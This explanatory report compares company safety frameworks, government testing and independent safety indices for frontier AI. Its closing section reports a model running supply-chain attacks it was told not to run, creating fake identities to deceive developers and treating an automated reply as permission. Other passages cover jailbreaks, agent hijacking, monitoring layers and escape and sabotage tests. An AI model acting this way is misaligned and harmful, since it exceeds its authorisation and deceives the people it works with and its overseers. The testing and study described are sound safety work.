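# How governments, independent indices and AI companies assess the risks of frontier AI

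## What is frontier AI risk, and who assesses it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. These models write software, answer questions in advanced science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, and a model that acts on its own could do things its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop.

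Three kinds of institution assess these dangers. The companies that build frontier models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, testing for and limiting severe risks from their own models. Governments test models and pass laws that bind the companies. Independent organisations publish safety indices, in which outside experts grade several companies on the same criteria. The three approaches began largely separately in 2023 and now rely on one another, mostly through the companies' frameworks.

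### Which models and which harms

Companies that made safety pledges at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the pledges in a public archive of AI policy. Under this definition, the threshold rises each time a better model appears. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), instead uses a fixed threshold. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with heavier duties for developers whose yearly revenue is above $500 million, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A fixed threshold is easier to check, but it can go out of date as developers learn to train strong models with less computing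 power, so a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

There is more agreement on the harms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports a growing consensus about what company frameworks should cover. A model might help people with few resources make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that only well-funded states could make before. It might find weaknesses in software and help attack hospitals, banks or power supplies. It might also speed up AI research so much that the people in charge cannot keep up, or pursue aims that conflict with its operators' intentions. When an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop, this is usually called loss of control.

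The evidence for these dangers is uneven. For biological weapons, it consists largely of tests that failed to show that models were safe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The evidence for cyberattacks is more direct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks on them without human guidance. Loss of control seemed the most speculative of the three dangers in 2023, but by September 2026 reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control had prompted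 President Trump to ask the companies for a voluntary safety pact, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

There is no common figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. In its first safety framework, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The Frontier Model Forum refers to tens of billions of dollars. California sets a far lower threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

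All of these definitions leave out many risks. Bengio and colleagues also discuss fraud, manipulation, unreliable answers and the effects of AI on jobs. The Frontier Model Forum defends the narrow focus by arguing that extreme harms could be sudden and irreversible, so a company might have no time to react once they began.

### Capability, risk and safeguard

A car illustrates the difference between a dangerous capability, a risk and a safeguard. A top speed of 250 kilometres an hour is a capability, whether or not anyone ever drives the car that fast. The risk combines how likely people are to get hurt with how badly, and it depends on who drives, on which roads and in what traffic. Good brakes, seat belts and a speed limiter are safeguards, which lower the risk without changing the engine.

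A frontier model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus has a dangerous capability. The risk depends on who can use the model and on its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what that person could do without it. Directions that anyone can find in a library add little, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form. The company can reduce the risk with safeguards, such as a filter that blocks answers about the virus. It can also protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the filter.

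A tester who finds that a model can plan a cyberattack has measured a capability, but has not yet shown whether the company can safely release the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, company frameworks typically address capability first and then the remaining risk. If a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a set level of dangerous ability, the framework calls for stated safeguards. The company then assesses whether the risk that remains with those safeguards in place is acceptable.

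Unlike a car maker, which knows roughly what a new model will do before building it, an AI company may discover a model's ability only after training it. In 2023 Anthropic illustrated this by asking readers to imagine that each new car had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Frontier AI also has no close equivalent of the public crash test. In the United States, a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. For frontier AI, companies, governments and independent graders each do part of that work.

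### Where the three families came from

The first company framework was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became the separate organisation METR. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) distinguished deliberate misuse, for example by terrorists, from destruction caused by models that act against their designers' intent. OpenAI published its own framework before the end of the year.

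The Seoul summit turned this practice of a few companies into an expectation for the industry. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below a threshold. The commitments are voluntary, with no inspector or penalty, and the signatories may change their approach if they explain why.

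Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six of the original sixteen signatories are not on the list, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai. Neither had published a full framework by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, although the Seoul text calls for both.

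In 2023 AI companies did nearly all testing of the most advanced models themselves, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave this as a reason to found a public testing body, and added that some tests need secret knowledge about weapons that only a state can use. The institute opened on 2 November 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It tests leading models before their release, by agreement with their makers. Its founders said that it was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system "safe".

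The United States founded its own institute in 2023, within the Commerce Department. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments and had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Six months later it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its annual budget of $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News.

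Independent grading of AI companies began in October 2023, when researchers at Stanford University published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compared how much companies disclose about their models. Ratings of safety practices later came from the website AI Lab Watch, the French nonprofit SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *AI Safety Index* is now in its fourth edition. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, and the highest overall grade was a C+.

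### How the families became linked

Lawmakers in both Europe and California built their rules for managing extreme risks on the frameworks that companies already had, rather than writing entirely new ones.

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text, which commits each signatory to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, implement it and notify the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google,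 Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. One document can serve both California and the EU, and METR (2025)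 has drafted a sample framework that draws on the Californian law and the European Code.

The graders work from the same documents. One of the six areas in the *AI Safety Index* is the quality of each company's safety framework, which reviewers judge using indicators from SaferAI. The index's indicators also include whether a company has signed the European Code and the Seoul commitments, and reviewers receive a summary of the relevant laws as background.

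Under this arrangement, much depends on how well companies write their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Scores were low partly because of wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which makes it impossible for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A regulator who has to enforce such wording faces the same difficulty. The Californian approach may even reward vagueness, since a company that promises less is less likely to violate its own framework. However, the European Code requires measurable risk levels, and a vague framework should receive a poor public grade.

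| Family | Who runs it | Is it binding? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks (example: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy) | The company that builds the model | Voluntary in origin; SB 53 and the EU rules now attach legal duties | Thresholds, safeguards and decisions about development and release |
| Government tools (example: UK AISI) | Public testing institutes, regulators and legislatures | Testing rests on agreement with companies; laws are binding | Test findings, legal duties and penalties |
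| Independent indices (example: the *AI Safety Index*) | Nonprofits and university researchers | No | Public grades and recommendations |

### Four points of comparison

The three families answer different questions, so comparing them on four points is more useful than ranking them. Scope is which companies, models and kinds of harm an assessment covers. Timing is when in a model's life the assessment takes place, from training through internal deployment (a company's use of the model in its own work) to public release and afterwards. Evidence is the information assessors rely on, including how much of it anyone outside the company can check. Accountability is who must answer, and to whom, when an assessment proves wrong or a company ignores it.

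## How does a company framework turn a test result into a decision?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same sequence to turn a test result into a decision, though they use different terms. Each company names a risk, works out how the harm would happen, sets a capability threshold, tests the model against it, adds safeguards, judges how much risk remains and decides whether to go ahead.

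Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

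### One risk from start to finish

A company first has to define a risk from its model precisely enough to test for it. Anthropic, for example, treats helping someone make a known biological weapon and helping someone invent a new one as separate risks. Many more people could copy a known pathogen than could design a new one, so the two risks call for different tests and safeguards.

The company then builds a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, with what resources and through which steps. In a biological attack, for example, the attacker has to choose a biological agent, obtain or make it, and release it. The AI model matters at the steps where the attacker would fail without it. A chatbot may add little for a state laboratory that already has the expertise, but a biology graduate working alone may lack practical knowledge that a model can supply. Google looks for the main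 foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm along them.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. A model reaches Google's threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm "at severe scale". It reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats.

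All three companies measure this help against a world with weaker AI. Google compares the model with having no generative AI, and OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares it with the best models of 2023. If the companies used today's internet and chatbots as the baseline, the measured help would shrink each time a rival released a stronger model, and a very dangerous model could seem to add almost nothing.

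Because none of the thresholds is a number, someone must judge whether a model's test scores amount to "significant" help. Anthropic originally specified in advance which tests would determine whether a model had reached a threshold. In October 2024 it switched to requiring a reasoned case that a model was still far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that a drawback of this flexibility is that companies may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment.

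Next, testers may question the model about laboratory work, or give it to one group of novices and compare their progress with that of a group without it. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers therefore try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. Google gives its models extra computing time and software that lets them use tools, to approximate the systems that people will later build with them. Elicitation can easily fall short. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or taking many answers and keeping the best. It considered the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

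A model can also improve between tests. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its main thresholds so that it has a warning before a model crosses a main one. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety margin in the scale of training, but the company dropped that figure in 2024 because nobody could confidently say how large the margin should be.

In practice, the most important test result has often been an inconclusive one. A company that cannot show that its model is below a threshold acts as if the model had crossed it. Several companies added biological safeguards in 2025 for this reason, and OpenAI applied the same rule to hacking in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capabilities. It based this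 on its own tests and expert assessments.

The company now chooses safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic described a design with four layers. Access controls determine who can use the model and on what terms, so a vetted partner can have looser filters if its work requires them. Other AI models, called classifiers, scan questions and answers in real time and can stop an answer partway through. A slower system then reviews conversations more thoroughly, using a cheaper model to flag suspicious ones for a stronger model to examine. Finally, staff look for and quickly patch jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the filters.

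To judge the risk that remains, the company has to estimate how hard these layers are to beat. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. It has also built an automated system to attack its own filters, and compared that system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has met its goal of having an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants together. This is useful evidence about the filters, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

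Google considers how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar ones and how well the safeguards performed in tests. If the model has reached a critical threshold, Google also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. Google acknowledges that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation".

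The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it noted that OpenAI generally did not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". Google's framework is similarly vague because it attaches no figure to its "acceptable level" of risk.

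In the last step, the company decides whether to release the model with its filters, restrict it to vetted users, or hold it back while engineers improve the safeguards. At Google, an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before a public release. For misuse risks such as biological weapons, Google does not require this acceptance for internal use or further development. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions deal with misuse by staff. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and also during development for models that reach its Critical threshold.

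### Where the three frameworks differ

The frameworks are most similar on known biological weapons, differ more on new weapons, and differ most on AI systems that speed up AI research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Names for thresholds | Capability or usage thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
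| Known biological weapons | Significant help to people with a basic technical background | Meaningful help to novices | Uplift to people with low to medium resources, at severe scale |
| New biological weapons | A well-resourced team no longer needs a world-leading specialist | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat | No separate level |
| AI research | Models replace all research staff, or progress doubles in pace | At Critical, fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Progress accelerates substantially; a higher level for full automation of any research team |
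| Role of competitors | Some promises to delay depend on Anthropic's lead or on rivals' safeguards | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Google considers rivals' models when judging the risk it adds |

Google added its Tracked levels in 2026 to catch harm that would be significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls this an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

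Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it is to turn a worry into something measurable. The company wants to detect when AI systems improve their successors so quickly that people can no longer keep up. One sign would be a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other would be that the rate of progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automated research.

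Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years of progress in one. If a company normally trains with three times as much computing power each year and also makes its methods three times as efficient, its effective scale grows ninefold a year. Two such years would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so the company would have to achieve an 81-fold increase in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity is a less demanding threshold, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

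Anthropic rewrote this definition twice between April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version excludes cases where AI tools contribute a great deal but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy permits this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Allowing forecasts makes sense because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time test scores show it. But a forecast is harder to check than a test score, and Zinner points out that the filing did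 not identify the future models or give the expected size of the acceleration.

### Protecting the weights

Because stolen weights run without the company's filters, each framework pairs limits on what users can do with security against theft.

Google bases its security levels on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, at level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, at level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, at level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and at level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of specific measures.

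For biological uplift, Google recommends an intermediate "Security level 2+". Possible measures include a team that watches for insider threats, background checks on staff with sensitive access, mock attacks that imitate well-resourced hackers, and round-the-clock incident response. Google reasons that the people who would gain the most from biological help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the model's weights. This is reasonable if the thieves use the model themselves, but weaker if a more capable group steals the weights and then leaks them, a danger Google mentions in the same entry.

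Google recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and level 4 for those that can fully automate it. Level 4 could slow a company's work considerably, and Google says the whole industry would have to adopt it.

Anthropic also recommends stronger security for the industry than it promises for itself. It advises all frontier developers to reach roughly RAND's security level 4 once models can replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard and says it will apply them to more kinds of use. In 2024 Anthropic planned for that standard to include temporary access to the weights, approval by more than one person, and decoy weights to expose intruders. In May 2025 it stopped requiring the standard to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger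 came mainly from large numbers of people using a jailbreak, and that few employees would be capable of theft.

By late 2026 Anthropic was putting more work into security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of fixes suggests serious effort, but also that the systems had many security issues.

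Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) has a similar name to its frontier framework, but it is a guide to securing AI systems. It covers security foundations, attack detection, automated defences, consistent controls, adapting to new threats and end-to-end risk assessment. A hospital that installs a chatbot could use SAIF to protect patient records and stop outsiders from tampering with the system, but would not learn from it whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. Google uses SAIF to carry out the security measures in its frontier framework, and uses the frontier framework's own thresholds and tests to judge whether a model is dangerous.

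### What the law requires a framework to contain

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, tests models against them and chooses safeguards. The developer must explain how it reviews this work before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to serious incidents, internal governance, the use of recognised standards and the risk that a model used inside the company evades human oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

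A company that signs the European Code of Practice must explain more of its reasoning. It must define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It must justify those levels, outline the safeguards for each, and estimate when a model will reach the next one. It must also set points during development that trigger extra tests, assign responsibility for each risk, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed.

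Neither California's law nor the EU Code sets the thresholds. A company could set a high threshold and modest safeguards and still comply with California's law, provided it published them and kept to them. The AI Office has more grounds to challenge a company under the Code, because a signatory must justify its choices and accept only risks that meet the criteria it has stated.

The companies have also begun to separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices match the Californian law and the European Code. Its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. This separation makes it easier for a company to keep ambitious aims in a voluntary policy, but a regulator may not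 be able to enforce everything in that policy.

### Competitors and the pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The promise always left some room for judgement. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, if Anthropic could not immediately put the required safeguards in place, it had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime, which did not necessarily mean stopping.

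In March 2025, Anthropic had already dropped a related promise to define the tests for each level of danger before it built models at the level below. It had decided that dangerous abilities did not develop in such distinct steps. Two months later it released Claude 4 Opus. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises without drawing attention to the change, though Anthropic had recorded it in the policy's published change log.

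The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. In its view, if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

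What remains of the pledge depends on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
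- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause in that situation. This is a serious gap because, as Mathur reports, Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

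OpenAI and Google may also take competitors' safeguards into account. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. It would first have to confirm the rival's release, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google may consider a release less risky if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if its protection at least matches that of comparable models.

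These clauses are based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. If anyone can already get biological help from a model without filters, a second such model may change little. But every company can make the same argument, and each release raises the level of danger that the next company treats as normal, even though the companies chose fixed baselines for measuring uplift. Anthropic tries to limit this by promising to report absolute risk too. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

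Critics accept some of Anthropic's reasoning but object to how it treated a public promise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change before it broke the old rule. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes later agreements between companies and governments harder. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is milder, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company will not keep. GovAI does worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The objection about trust seems stronger, because a conditional pledge depends on competitors believing one another, and Anthropic has shown that it may rewrite a pledge when the pressure grows.

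Anthropic later slowed down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

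TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blogger does believe Anthropic delayed something, because its share prospectus disclosed a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk.

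## What tools do governments use to assess a model?

Outsiders can rarely check a company's assessment of its own model. Governments assess AI risks with self-assessment guides and hands-on testing. An organisation works through a self-assessment guide by itself, usually without showing anyone its answers. In hands-on testing, government scientists run a model to find out what it can do. Of the two, only testing can show whether a particular frontier model is dangerous.

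### Self-assessment guides

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where the system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on the most serious ones).

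The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2020, is a checklist of questions under seven headings, including human oversight, privacy and fairness. A hospital that wants to use AI to read scans could work through it to consider whether a doctor can overrule the system and whether the system works equally well for all patients. ALTAI doesn't include a test of whether a model can help make a virus or break into a network, and it doesn't set a capability threshold.

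Many organisations also use such guides as security manuals. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examined how well NIST's framework, ALTAI and a British toolkit on AI and data protection serve that purpose. Five researchers each read the guides line by line, looking for any recommendation that could weaken security or expose sensitive data if an organisation followed it as written. They discarded concerns they could not agree on, and four industry experts checked the rest. The researchers also rated how likely each problem was, from 1 to 5, and how severe, from 1 to 4.

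The study found 136 concerns. By its measure, NIST's framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. Much of the problem was missing detail. For example, the guides gave too little direction on managing AI components from outside suppliers.

The researchers' separate readings agreed closely, so the list does not depend much on who read the text. But the ratings are judgements about possible breaches, not counts of real ones, so the percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers accept that ALTAI and the British toolkit had other purposes, so the audit does not show that either tool fails at its own task. An organisation using even a much better guide would still be assessing itself.

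### How government testers get access and what they test

UK AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements to test models, so neither can demand access to an unreleased model. Testing under these agreements can continue after release. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to evaluate models.

Companies often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a filter blocked every question about explosives, testers would learn that the filter worked but not whether the model could answer. Testers assess the safeguards separately by trying to get past them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute* describes how the time UK AISI needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between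 two generations of models. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

When the UK government renamed UK AISI in February 2025, it narrowed the institute's remit to serious risks with security implications. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excludes bias and freedom of speech. In practice the institute's work is broader, and its research index includes studies of whether models can persuade people, escape from a sealed test environment or sabotage safety research.

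CAISSI focuses on national security, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the progress of foreign competitors. It also develops tests with outside partners, such as DualChem, which it built with the company Scale AI. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models answered about half correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use.

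### Who receives the results

Testers usually report flaws directly to the company so that it can fix them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case from July 2025, when the American testers examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

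Other parts of government also receive findings. In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that gives feedback on the tests. Evaluators from those agencies may take part in them, and some of the work happens in classified settings.

In Britain the results can reach the prime minister. UK AISI wrote to Andy Burnham in November 2026 about the growing risks of AI, and he asked it to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the institute warned him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

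The public receives only what the institutes choose, or have permission, to publish.

### A test of hacking ability

Tests of hacking ability quickly become too easy. UK AISI's two earlier simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model being tested was given initial access. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, according to AISI.

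The institute then built a harder test, Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test as a simulated company that does sensitive research, with separate zones for its offices, system management and research. UK AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike many hacking exercises, the test had no planted route to the target.

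Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without any login details. It had to recover the password hash of the research zone's main administrator. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can use to gain control. The testers told the model its goal but gave it no hints about how to reach it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
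|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. Its head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to go unsolved for much longer, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

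A setup mistake made the test easier than the institute intended by letting the models pose as machines already inside the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that this put them in the position of an attacker who has already broken in. The result is therefore weak evidence that they could have entered from outside. It is better evidence of progress between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

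Other conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and no security team was watching the network. The network was simpler than most real ones, with no cloud services or real users. However, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have produced stronger results. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

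The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up but said it did not show that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had stronger protections against misuse. This matters for the risk from the public product, but does not change what the test showed about the model's underlying ability.

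### A test of unwanted behaviour

Zero Energy measured what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. UK AISI also tests whether models launch attacks that nobody authorised. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave the model a simulated security exercise in which some software was off limits. It watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts harmful code into software that other people will install.

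Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated.

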